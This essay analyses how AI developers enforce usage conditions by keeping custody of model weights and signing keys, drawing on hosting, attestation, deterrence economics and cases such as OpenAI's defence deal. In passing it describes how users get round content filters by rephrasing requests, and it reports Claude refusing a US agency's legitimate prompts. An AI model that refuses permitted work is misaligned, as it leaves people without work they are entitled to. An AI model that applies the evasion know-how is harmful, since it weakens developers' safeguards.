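# Enforcing conditions on AI deployers by keeping control of model weights and signing keys

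## What a developer can hand over and what it can keep

AI developers usually attach conditions when they supply a model to others. The contract can limit who runs the model, in which country, for how long and for what kind of work. Courts enforce contracts slowly and after a breach, but a developer can also enforce its conditions technically, by keeping some of the files and secrets the model needs to run and handing over the rest.

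Suppose a hospital wants to use a proprietary language model to summarise clinical notes and help with diagnosis. The law restricts where patient records may go, so the hospital wants to run the model on its own machines. The developer spent heavily on training and has agreed only to clinical use. It does not want the hospital to screen job applicants with the model or pass it to an affiliated insurer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a similar conflict in healthcare, in which strict rules protect the records, the model's publisher wants to protect its investment, and traditional deployment requires each side to trust the other. There is demand for a solution. An engineer at the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, quoted on a marketing page of the security vendor Fortanix, says Fortanix's technology lets healthcare, government and finance customers run ElevenLabs models on their own servers.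 Attempts to protect both sides predate today's chatbots. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes MLCapsule, a system published in 2021 that ran a provider's model in an isolated environment on the user's own device, so that the inputs stayed local and the model's parameters stayed hidden.

The developer is the organisation that trained the model and sets the conditions on its use. The deployer, here the hospital, is the organisation that runs the model or builds a service on it. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a readable copy of them and suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Custody means actual control over who can read, use or copy something, which is separate from legal ownership. If the developer sends the hospital a readable copy of the weights, the developer still owns the model, but the hospital has custody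 of that copy. A usage condition is any limit the developer sets on who may run the model, where, with what software, how much, for how long or for what purpose. Monitoring means observation of prompts, outputs or purposes by the developer or someone who reports to it, so an automatic filter that blocks some prompts and reports to nobody is not monitoring.

### Why a readable copy is hard to take back

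If the hospital had leased a scanner, the leasing company could collect it at the end of the term, leaving the hospital without one. Weights are a file, so the hospital could keep a copy that works exactly as well as the original. The largest current models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single cheap disk.

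If the hospital deletes its copy of the weights in front of a witness when the contract ends, the developer learns only that one copy is gone. Although the hospital could prove that it has a copy by running the model, even an honest hospital cannot prove that no forgotten backup remains in another building or with a contractor. A promise to return the weights is therefore a promise about the hospital's future conduct, which the developer cannot check by inspecting what comes back.

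In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose models that run locally but only with the owner's permission. They write that creators who release readable weights give up direct control over later use, the means to enforce safety constraints, and a lasting way to charge. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that private supply has the same problem, because once weights leave the builder's data centre, the builder has no technical way to enforce the contract.

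That is true of weights that arrive in readable form and stay readable. The developer can avoid the situation by keeping control of a critical artefact, something the deployer needs to run or update the model. The artefact may be the readable weights, the key that decrypts them, or the key that signs licences and updates.

### Encryption, signatures and sealed hardware

Encryption makes a file useless to anyone who lacks the decryption key, a secret far shorter than the file. The developer can therefore send the hospital terabytes of encrypted weights over an ordinary network and concentrate on guarding the key. This protection ends when the model runs, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the calculation needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted throughout, but Cheng and colleagues report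 that it often takes a thousand to a hundred thousand times the computing resources of ordinary computation and call it infeasible for full-scale language models. The weights therefore have to sit in readable form in some machine's memory, and their secrecy depends on who can read that memory.

The holder of a secret signing key can use it to digitally sign a program, a licence or a statement. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the contents since. This lets a device refuse software or licences that the developer has not signed. However, the check shows only that somebody used the key. Help Net Security notes that a signature made by an attacker who has extracted the key from the hardware looks the same as an authorised one.

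Trusted execution environments address the memory problem. Each is a protected area of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the hardware shuts out the operating system's kernel, which can normally inspect everything on the machine, and disables the debugging features that would let someone trace or change the running program. The hardware can also produce a signed statement of which hardware and software is running, which engineers call attestation. The processor measures the software as it loads, in effect taking a digest that changes if anyone changes the code, and signs the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a remote party can trace that signature back to the chip's manufacturer. The developer can thus check remotely what the hospital's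 machine is running, and release the decryption key only if the result is satisfactory.

For a large model, the protected area must also cover the accelerators, the separate chips that do most of the arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues thought this ruled the method out for models with billions of parameters, because suitable commercial graphics processors were not yet available. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic named NVIDIA's H100 as an accelerator with this protection built in. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, has run a key-release exchange on an H100.

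The developer still has to trust the chip maker to have designed the protection well and kept its own signing keys safe. It also has to trust the hospital not to attack the hardware, since a hospital that owns the server can open it at any time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, points out that designers of trusted execution environments aim to stop software attacks, and that physical attacks fall outside the design.

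### Four arrangements

With these tools, a developer can choose how much control of a model to hand over. The table lists four common arrangements, starting with the one in which the developer keeps the most control.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can stop the model | Who can see its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosted by the developer or its cloud partner | The developer; also the cloud partner, unless technical barriers keep its staff out | The developer or the cloud partner, by refusing requests; the deployer, by ceasing to send them | The deployer; also whoever operates the service, unless it has shut itself out |
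| Encrypted weights on the deployer's machines | The developer; the deployer only if it defeats the hardware | The deployer at any time; the developer when the model next needs a key | The deployer |
| Readable weights under contract | The developer and the deployer | The deployer; the developer only through the courts | The deployer, plus any auditor the contract admits |
| Public download | Anyone | Each holder, for its own copy | Each holder, for its own copy |

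NVIDIA has published a reference design for running encrypted weights on a customer's machines. The developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code, while the customer decides which inputs go in, where outputs go and what anyone may log. The developer sees neither inputs nor outputs. NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, says that a hosted service protects the developer's intellectual property, open weights protect the customer's data, and its own design protects both. That comparison is fair about secrecy, but secrecy doesn't ensure that the hospital sticks to clinical work, and the developer is less likely to find out whether it does than if it hosted the model itself.

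It has also become harder to tell from the hardware's location whether a model is hosted or deployed locally. In December 2026 AWS began to offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through AI Factories, installations that it runs inside customers' own data centres. The customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS supplies the chips, networks and storage, according to Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that the installation stays tied to a region of AWS's public cloud for management, and that customers do not operate the models independently. For purposes of custody, a hospital with such a system on site is therefore still using a hosted model. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that neither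 AWS nor Anthropic can access the customer's data, because the hardware allows "zero operator access". This is the companies' own claim, but if it is true, they keep custody of the model without being able to see how it is used. Google has a comparable offer, which Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes as Gemini models on dedicated, Google-managed hardware connected to the customer's local network.

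A developer that hosts its own model may not physically control the hardware either. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of graphics processors, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up that control when they serve models from third-party data centres. The cloud company, rather than the developer, may also handle the prompts. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* says that on Amazon's Bedrock service, "AWS is the data processor".

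### Excluding, shaping and knowing

Which of its usage conditions can a developer still enforce by controlling access instead of observing use? In the case considered here, the developer keeps custody of a critical artefact, such as the model weights or a signing key, but sees no prompts or outputs and has no independent account of what the deployer is trying to achieve.

The word "control" covers three different powers. Excluding means deciding who can run the model and being able to withdraw that permission. Shaping means deciding what the model will do for those who can run it, through training or through software wrapped around it. Knowing means finding out what people use it for. A conventional hosted service gives one company all three, and Cheng and colleagues accordingly write of hosts' "complete control over model execution", which supports both charging for the model and governing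 its use. The distinction matters more under other arrangements, where one company may no longer hold all three powers.

The Canadian developer Cohere sells Model Vault, a hosted service that gives each customer its own installation. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere says customers' data is off-limits to both Cohere and the cloud providers. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can confirm that it does not log or leak data. Cohere hosts the model and can still refuse to serve a customer, but if its claim is true, it cannot see what that customer asks.

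A developer can shape a model without being able to exclude anyone, at least for a while. If it trains the model to refuse certain requests and then publishes the weights, every downloaded copy starts with those refusals, but the developer cannot stop a downloader from retraining the model to remove them. A developer can also know about misuse without being able to shape or exclude. If the hospital holds readable weights and the contract provides for audits, an auditor may discover that the personnel department has been using the model, and the developer will then know of a breach that it has no technical means of ending.

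Knowledge of misuse can also end up with the customer rather than the developer. Google may log prompts and responses to its frontier models to detect abuse, but Google Cloud says it keeps those logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, and under some contracts Google has no right to have a person review them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that leaves more control with the customer. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, but customers can keep the activity data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and warnings go directly to the customer's staff, with no human review by Anthropic required. This design is sensible against a thief who has stolen a hospital employee's credentials, but it does much less against a hospital whose management has decided to break the terms,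 because the warning goes to the hospital.

Anthropic also gives the best reason to doubt that the other two powers can replace knowing. It argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a system that examines each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. It introduced 30-day retention for this reason. The argument counts against relying on a filter that checks one prompt at a time, however well the developer has secured it against tampering. The argument is weaker against conditions that do not depend on content, such as an expiry date or a list of approved machines.

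To exclude a deployer by withholding the key as a penalty, a developer must first detect a violation, which can be hard. In the hospital's case, a request to summarise a patient's history looks the same whether the summary is for a doctor or the affiliated insurer, and the weights, the key and the attestation report are identical in both cases.

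## Which conditions can be enforced without watching use

The hospital's licence could contain several conditions besides the clinical one, and a developer that sees no prompts can enforce some of them much better than others. Each condition depends on a different fact, such as who is asking for access, what the date is or which program the machine has loaded, and some of these facts are easy to check remotely. A gate is whatever checks the fact and then lets the model run or stops it. It can be a login service, a server that releases decryption keys, or a licence check on the hospital's own machine. Six kinds of fact cover most licence terms.

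| Kind of condition | Example | Fact the gate needs | Where the gate can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The hospital may run the model and its affiliated insurer may not | Who is requesting access | A certificate or key that the developer issued to the hospital |
| Location and hardware | The model may run only on eight listed servers in the hospital's basement | Which machine is running it, and where that machine stands | Attestation for the machine; less direct evidence for the place |
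| Software configuration | The model may run only inside a serving program that the developer has approved | Which code the machine has loaded | Attestation |
| Quantity | The hospital may produce at most 100,000 summaries a month | How many it has produced so far | A counter that the hospital cannot reset |
| Duration | Permission ends on 31 December | Today's date | A clock that the hospital cannot set, or the developer's own calendar if the model needs a fresh key each month |
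| Purpose | Clinical care only | What people will do with the output | Usually nowhere |

Conditions on software configuration are probably the easiest to enforce, because attestation is designed to report which code has loaded. It does not detect flaws in that code, so if the developer approves a serving program with a security flaw, attestation will still correctly confirm that the program is running.

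An identity check confirms that a request came with the right credential. Suppose a developer ties a hospital's key to the hospital's own servers so that nobody can copy it to an insurer. A hospital clerk can still type in the insurer's questions and email back the answers. The check controls who operates the model but doesn't stop the insurer from benefiting from it.

Similarly, a chip's signature identifies the chip but not its location. If the hospital ships a server to a clinic abroad, the signature stays valid, so the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as how fast the server answers a message, which puts an upper limit on its distance. Even a server that never leaves the basement can serve users on another continent remotely.

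Counters and clocks fail if the hospital can tamper with them. If technicians restore a saved copy of yesterday's machine, they also restore yesterday's count, and if the machine takes the date from the hospital's network, the hospital can supply a false one. Engineers have remedies for both problems. Conditions on purpose are harder to enforce, and better engineering does not remove the difficulty.

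### Why a gate cannot settle purpose

The argument has three premises:

1. A gate decides only on the information that reaches it.
2. A permitted use and a forbidden use often send it the same information.
3. Given the same information, a gate makes the same decision.

When a permitted use and a forbidden one produce identical requests, a gate alone cannot allow the first and block the second. It can act only on the information it receives, so any difference in how it treated the two would be arbitrary. The argument depends on how often different purposes produce identical requests.

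In the hospital they often do, as with the patient summary that could go to a doctor or to the insurer. Sometimes the forbidden purpose does not exist yet when the gate checks the request. A doctor may request a summary in March for clinical reasons and the insurer may ask for the file in June, so no check in March could have detected the insurer's purpose.

The developer could require the hospital to state a purpose with every request, but the gate would receive only that statement, which a dishonest hospital could falsify. Such statements have some value in a lawsuit, since a false declaration may be easier to prove than a breach of a vague clause, but then the court is enforcing the condition.

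Gates can still restrict some purposes, because the text of a request sometimes reveals them. If the personnel department asks the model to rank twelve CVs for a nursing post, a filter inside the sealed environment could recognise the request and refuse it without telling anyone. Filters work best where the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a nerve agent, because then the reason for asking matters less. Ranking CVs is harmless in itself and forbidden only by the licence. To get around the filter, a personnel officer who is refused can delete the job title and ask for a summary of each person's experience, one person at a time.

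Other purposes require a particular setting, which the developer can try to enforce. The sealed software might accept only documents that the hospital's patient-record system has digitally signed. CVs would then fail the check unless the hospital, which runs the record system, chose to sign them. The insurer's use would still pass, since it needs the same patient records as the doctor's. With a filter or a restriction on inputs, the developer enforces a substitute for the purpose condition, and even strict enforcement misses every violation that the substitute doesn't cover.

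### Code locks on nuclear weapons

The United States met the same limit when it stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, quotes an account of American inspectors finding foreign pilots at air bases in Germany and Turkey sitting in aircraft that carried fully operational American bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry said he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission, an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

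In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces. The memorandum is dated 6 June, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents the order as a response to the crisis. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things such a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty: stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, and make a stolen weapon useless to whoever had seized it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would protect well against a deranged individual and would deter troops. Full protection against seizure would need a further mechanism to destroy the weapon if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

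All four aims concern who can set the weapon off, not its target. The US Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* defines the lock, called a permissive action link, as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks describes American safeguards as focused on preventing use before the president has authorised it. A crew with the right code can arm the weapon, and neither description suggests that the lock receives information about where the crew is going.

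The lock's protection also depends on the people who hold the code. Wiesner pointed out in his memorandum that any level of command could hold it. If circumstances demanded it, commanders could even give the code to the American custodian in the field, who would then have the same control as before the lock was fitted.

Weapons designers did add conditions about the setting. According to the handbook, an environmental sensing device stops a weapon from arming until it has undergone the physical conditions of its delivery system, such as the acceleration of flight. Anderson reports that missile warheads had to be subjected to zero gravity, and artillery shells to an acceleration of thousands of g. A thief therefore cannot simply set off a missile warhead in a lorry, but the sensor does not distinguish one city from another. Atomic demolition munitions, which soldiers carry to the target and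 detonate with a timer, appeared to have no distinctive environment to sense. A general-purpose language model presents the same difficulty, because almost every task reaches it as ordinary text.

Anderson gives the American rule for detonation as "authorization, environment, intent". "Intent" here means only that the commanding officer has unambiguously ordered the weapon's use, whatever the purpose. The president can take account of purpose earlier, when deciding whether to authorise the weapon's use, because releases are rare and he considers each one. A developer could also approve every job separately, but this would require monitoring, since it would have to know what each job was.

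### Withdrawal as a penalty

If a gate can't separate a forbidden purpose from a permitted one, the developer can still try to make the forbidden one unprofitable. It keeps something the hospital will need again, such as next month's key, and threatens to withhold it if a violation is discovered. A simple model shows how strong this threat is. Its numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

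Access is worth v per period to the hospital, net of the fee. A violation adds g in the period it happens. With probability p, the violation becomes known and the developer withdraws access from the next period on; otherwise it never becomes known. After withdrawal the hospital still gets r per period, perhaps from a rival's model, a retained copy or doing the work by hand. The hospital values a benefit in the next period at d times the same benefit now, where d is between 0 and 1.

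If the hospital always complies, its access is worth v + dv + d²v and so on, which adds up to v/(1 − d). If it violates once and then complies, it gets v + g now. From the next period it gets r with probability p and v with probability 1 − p, so its future is worth:

d·[p·r + (1 − p)·v]/(1 − d)

Subtracting one total from the other shows that the violation gains g and costs d·p·(v − r)/(1 − d). Compliance therefore pays if:

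g ≤ d·p·(v − r)/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the largest temptation the threat can deter. This limit is the same for a hospital that plans to violate in every period until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice each period. With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the limit is as follows.

| Chance of discovery, p | Value after withdrawal, r | Largest g that the threat deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
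| 0.1 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 0.18 |
| 0 | any value | 0 |
| any value | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, a hospital that depends entirely on the model will forgo a violation worth up to nearly a full period of access, even with only a one in ten chance of being caught. That limit falls to a fifth if the hospital has a good alternative, and to a tenth if the chance of discovery drops tenfold. If nobody ever finds out, or if the hospital does at least as well after withdrawal as before, the limit is zero or less and any profitable violation is worth committing.

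Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when it holds without a court or other outsider enforcing it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the general rule that a party stops keeping to the agreement if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. The model applies that rule to a deployer.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, study sellers who can sell poor goods at the price of good ones, when a buyer's only remedy is to stop buying. They first assume that all buyers learn of any cheating by the next period, which corresponds to p = 1. Even then, a perfectly competitive price does not keep sellers honest, because an honest seller earns nothing above its costs and so loses nothing when its customers leave. A seller gains by staying honest only if the price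 is high enough to give it a stream of future profit that it would lose by cheating.

With an AI licence, the buyer is the one who may cheat, so the lesson applies to the buyer's surplus. Suppose access is worth 10 per period to the hospital before fees, and the hospital has no alternative. If the developer charges 8, v is 2, and with p = 0.1 the threat deters temptations up to 1.8. If it charges 2, v is 8 and the limit rises to 7.2. A developer that takes nearly all of the model's value in fees can therefore deter only small temptations.

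The scale of cheating matters too. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm expands its output to profit from the deception. They calculate that at a real interest rate of 5 per cent, some price will keep firms honest as long as cheating does not raise output by more than 20 times what an honest firm would produce. A factory would struggle to expand that much, but a hospital using software could do so more easily, by running the model over its whole archive for the insurer. A monthly cap on summaries, which a gate can enforce, limits g, so a weaker threat is enough to secure compliance with a condition that the gate cannot enforce.

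An expiry date can also weaken deterrence. In the last period of a licence that nobody expects to be renewed, the hospital has no future access to lose, so the threat of withdrawing it deters nothing. The prospect of renewal restores the deterrent, especially if the terms improve over time. In *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Ray (2002) considers relationships where one party can commit to the current agreement and the other can renege. He proves that an efficient self-enforcing agreement must, after a finite time, give the party that can renege the best terms any such agreement could give it. By analogy, a developer might start the hospital on narrow access or a high fee and offer better terms later, which the hospital would lose if it broke the conditions.

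The hospital could also put something of its own at risk, which economists call a hostage. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialised investments. If the hospital rebuilds its record system around one developer's model, much of that work may be useless with another model, which lowers r. A cash deposit is more direct. If the hospital forfeits a deposit worth h in the period after any violation that comes to light, the limit rises by d·p·h. With r = 8 and p = 0.1, a deposit of 80 would raise the limit from 1.8 to 9. That is a large sum, equal to eight periods of access, and the hospital would have to trust the developer not to invent a violation to keep the money. A deposit can deter even a hospital with an equally good alternative, but only if violations sometimes come to light.

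### Who can discover a violation

People other than the developer can also discover breaches. An auditor who reports the hospital's purposes to the developer is monitoring on its behalf, but one who answers to a regulator could publish a finding of breach without giving the developer access to any prompts. Employees often know more than auditors. A clerk who runs CVs through the model may report it, but only if she knows that the licence forbids it, so the developer can raise the chance of discovery with little effort by publishing its conditions. Injured parties have the strongest motive to complain but often the least information. For example, a rejected applicant may never learn that a model read the application.

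In August 2025, journalists at the Guardian and the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that they had found Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store Palestinians' phone calls. Berger writes in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) that the storage reportedly began in 2022, and that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

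Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, by the company's president (Smith, 2025), reports that staff examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of the use of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. On 25 September Microsoft disabled specified services. The company's records could confirm quantity and location, but the allegation about purpose came from elsewhere. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

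The penalty may have had little effect. According to Guardian reporting excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Berger cites unnamed Israeli military officials who said the unit had backed up its data before the cut-off and that there was "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the Israeli military. The officials had reason to say this whether or not it was true. If it was true, r was close to v. However, the unit was moving its own recordings, which any large storage service could hold. A deployer that has never had readable weights cannot take the model with it, although it can use the time before a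 cut-off to prepare a rival's model.

Seven weeks passed between the first article and the cut-off, and a developer that wants to deny a customer time to prepare will be tempted to act faster. But hasty action brings mistakes, which also weaken the threat. Suppose the developer is so quick to believe allegations that a compliant hospital loses access with probability q in each period. The hospital now has less to gain from complying, and the limit becomes:

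d·(p − q)·(v − r)/(1 − d·(1 − q))

With p = 0.1 and r = 0, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 lowers the limit from 9 to about 3.1. The threat of withdrawing access has no deterrent effect if the developer withdraws it from innocent and guilty customers equally often.

The hospital also has to believe that the developer will carry out its threat. By the time the developer learns of a violation, the harm may be done, and withdrawal costs it the customer's fees. If the hospital expects the developer to act on only half of the violations it learns about, p is in effect halved, and the limit in the first row of the table falls from 9 to 4.5. Klein and Leffler's buyers can easily leave a dishonest seller because many others offer the same goods. A developer with thousands of small customers is in a similar position, since it loses little revenue by cutting off one hospital and has a reputation for strictness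 to protect among the rest. If a single ministry provides a large share of the developer's revenue, the ministry can reasonably doubt that the developer will cut it off.

A developer can reduce the cost by withdrawing only part of the service. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, and Smith said that its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. A lease also makes the threat easier to carry out, because access ends unless the developer renews it. The developer still loses revenue either way, and customers may prepare for the next withdrawal after seeing one. Berger warns that if such cut-offs become common, security agencies may avoid relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones, for their operations. Agencies that still buy from them could keep an alternative ready, which would raise r before any dispute began.

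## Keeping the weights on servers the developer or its cloud partner controls

The most direct way to keep readable weights away from the hospital is to leave them on the developer's servers. The hospital sends each patient record over a network and gets a summary back. Commercial developers were already selling access to models this way when Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the practice and presented it as a safety measure. The paper proposed that developers let people use powerful systems, usually through a cloud service, without giving them copies. The developer restricts what people can do with the system and keeps them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. The developer has to keep custody of the weights to keep the restrictions in place, but only some restrictions also require it to see what customers write.

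### The path of a hosted request

When a doctor asks for a summary, the hospital's software sends the record together with an API key, a secret string that identifies the hospital's account. The service first runs checks that don't require reading the record. It looks up the key and may also check which network address the request came from. It then checks whether the licence has expired, whether it covers this model, and whether the hospital has used up its 100,000 summaries for the month.

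The record then passes through an input filter, usually a classifier trained to sort text into categories such as harmless and forbidden. If the filter lets it through, the main model writes the summary, and a second filter may check the summary before it goes back to the doctor. Finally, the service makes a log entry, which may hold the full text or only the account, time and length.

| Step | Must software read the text? | Must the developer see the text? | What the step can enforce |
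|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | No | No | Who may use the model and, roughly, from where |
| Permission check | No | No | Which model and features, how much, until when |
| Input filter | Yes | No | Bans on recognisable requests |
| Main model | Yes | No | Refusals learned in training |
| Output filter | Yes | No | Bans on recognisable answers |
| Log | Only if it keeps the full text | Only to investigate what people used the model for | Billing and volume limits from totals; later penalties from text |

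A developer that never sees a filter's results will find the filter hard to improve, because customers have no reason to report the forbidden requests it lets through. They do complain when it refuses legitimate work, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did in 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

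### What hosting adds

Hosting prevents the hospital from tampering with the counters and clocks, since both now run on the developer's machines. The developer can refuse the next request as soon as it decides to, without going to court or waiting for a key to expire. It can also offer different customers different features. For example, the hospital might get a version that accepts only one document at a time, which would make it slower to run the whole archive for the insurer.

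The developer can also replace the model. If researchers discover that a certain phrasing makes the model ignore its training, the developer can install a corrected version, and every customer gets it with their next request. A hospital with its own readable copy of the weights could keep using the flawed version.

Once its access is cut off, the hospital has no weights to run. It still has every summary it received, and it could use them to train another model. Hosting also doesn't help enforce conditions about what the model is used for, because the developer still can't distinguish a request for the doctor from one for the insurer.

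### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day and updated on 2 March, lists three red lines: the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

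Under the contract, the Department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", within limits. It may not let them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The March amendment bars the Department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data.

OpenAI says its red lines are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's, for three reasons. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the safeguards around the model, and can update its classifiers. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also stay involved. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Department violates the terms.

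Of these, only the restriction to the cloud is enforced purely by custody of the weights. The Department has no copy to load onto a drone, so a weapon that must work without a connection cannot run the model, and OpenAI doesn't need to read any prompts to ensure this. A weapon with a data link could in principle receive its targets from a model in a distant data centre, although delays and jamming would make this less attractive. OpenAI's argument that its cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons at all, because they would need the model on the device, therefore seems too strong. The cloud restriction is a substitute for the red line on weapons that covers only some of the cases.

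The March update also restricts who may use the service. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use it without a new agreement. If OpenAI controls who gets an account, it can enforce this by refusing accounts to those agencies. An officer elsewhere in the Department could still pass answers to them, as the hospital's clerk could pass answers to the insurer.

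For the other red lines, OpenAI relies on knowing how the Department uses the models. It says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the lines, "including running and updating classifiers". Classifiers can help OpenAI verify this only if it receives their results, which is a form of monitoring. The cleared staff also monitor the Department insofar as they observe what it does and report back. A developer could keep its model off drones without seeing any prompts or outputs, but it could not claim to verify that the Department respected the other red lines.

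Even with monitoring, it may be difficult to verify that the conditions are being met. The surveillance clause covers intentional use, and the weapons clause depends on whether the rules require human control, but neither the intent nor the rules need appear in a prompt. If an analyst asks the model to match two lists of addresses, a classifier may be unable to tell whether the people are Americans or why the analyst wants the lists matched. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that AI can assemble scattered and "individually innocuous" data into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. If each piece is innocuous, a classifier that checks one request at a time will find little to flag. The cleared staff could ask the analyst about the purpose, but secrecy rules may limit what they can tell colleagues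 without clearances.

OpenAI says only that it could terminate the contract after a violation, and that it does not expect one. Termination would be quick if OpenAI can switch the service off itself. Its announcement does not say who operates the servers. If a government contractor runs them, OpenAI may need the contractor's help to shut the service off.

Amodei was much harsher. The district court describes an article in The Information that claims to reproduce a memo he sent to employees on 27 February, in which he reportedly dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His company had just lost its dispute with the Department over usage restrictions, as well as a contract that went to OpenAI. It also isn't clear from the label alone which safeguard he expected to fail. OpenAI answers that other developers had reduced or removed their safeguards for national security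 customers and relied mainly on written usage policies.

The court's account of Anthropic's arrangement partly supports OpenAI's comparison. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the system could not block anything. Anthropic's limits on the Department were purely contractual. If OpenAI runs classifiers that can block requests and report to it, its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. But most of that advantage comes from filtering and monitoring. Keeping control of the weights makes it harder for the Department to remove those safeguards, but would not by itself reveal a violation.

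### Withdrawing access from Cursor

A developer that keeps its models hosted can also end a deployer's access before observing any violation. Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers use models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX.

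OpenAI therefore based its decision on the new owner's record and did not need to know what Cursor's users had typed. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. Such a clause lets the developer enforce a condition on ownership using public information.

OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, until 12 November, and said it would provide no new models in the meantime. Withholding new models does little damage at first, but the damage grows as competitors get better ones. Some users switch to new models quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI laboratory using Claude through false accounts, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

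OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it on 12 November, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it set no new end date. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor, by then renamed Grok Build, would carry the whole GPT-6 family, including the advanced Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI said the deal included stronger protections governing the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic notes that the protections remain vague.

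The threat of a cut-off may have won OpenAI the protections it wanted, or OpenAI may have found the cut-off too costly. Clubic relays speculation by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI did not want to stop serving a popular programming tool while trying to raise revenue before its stock market listing. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. But other large customers have now seen OpenAI announce a cut-off, let the date pass and then expand the service, and they may take its next announcement less seriously.

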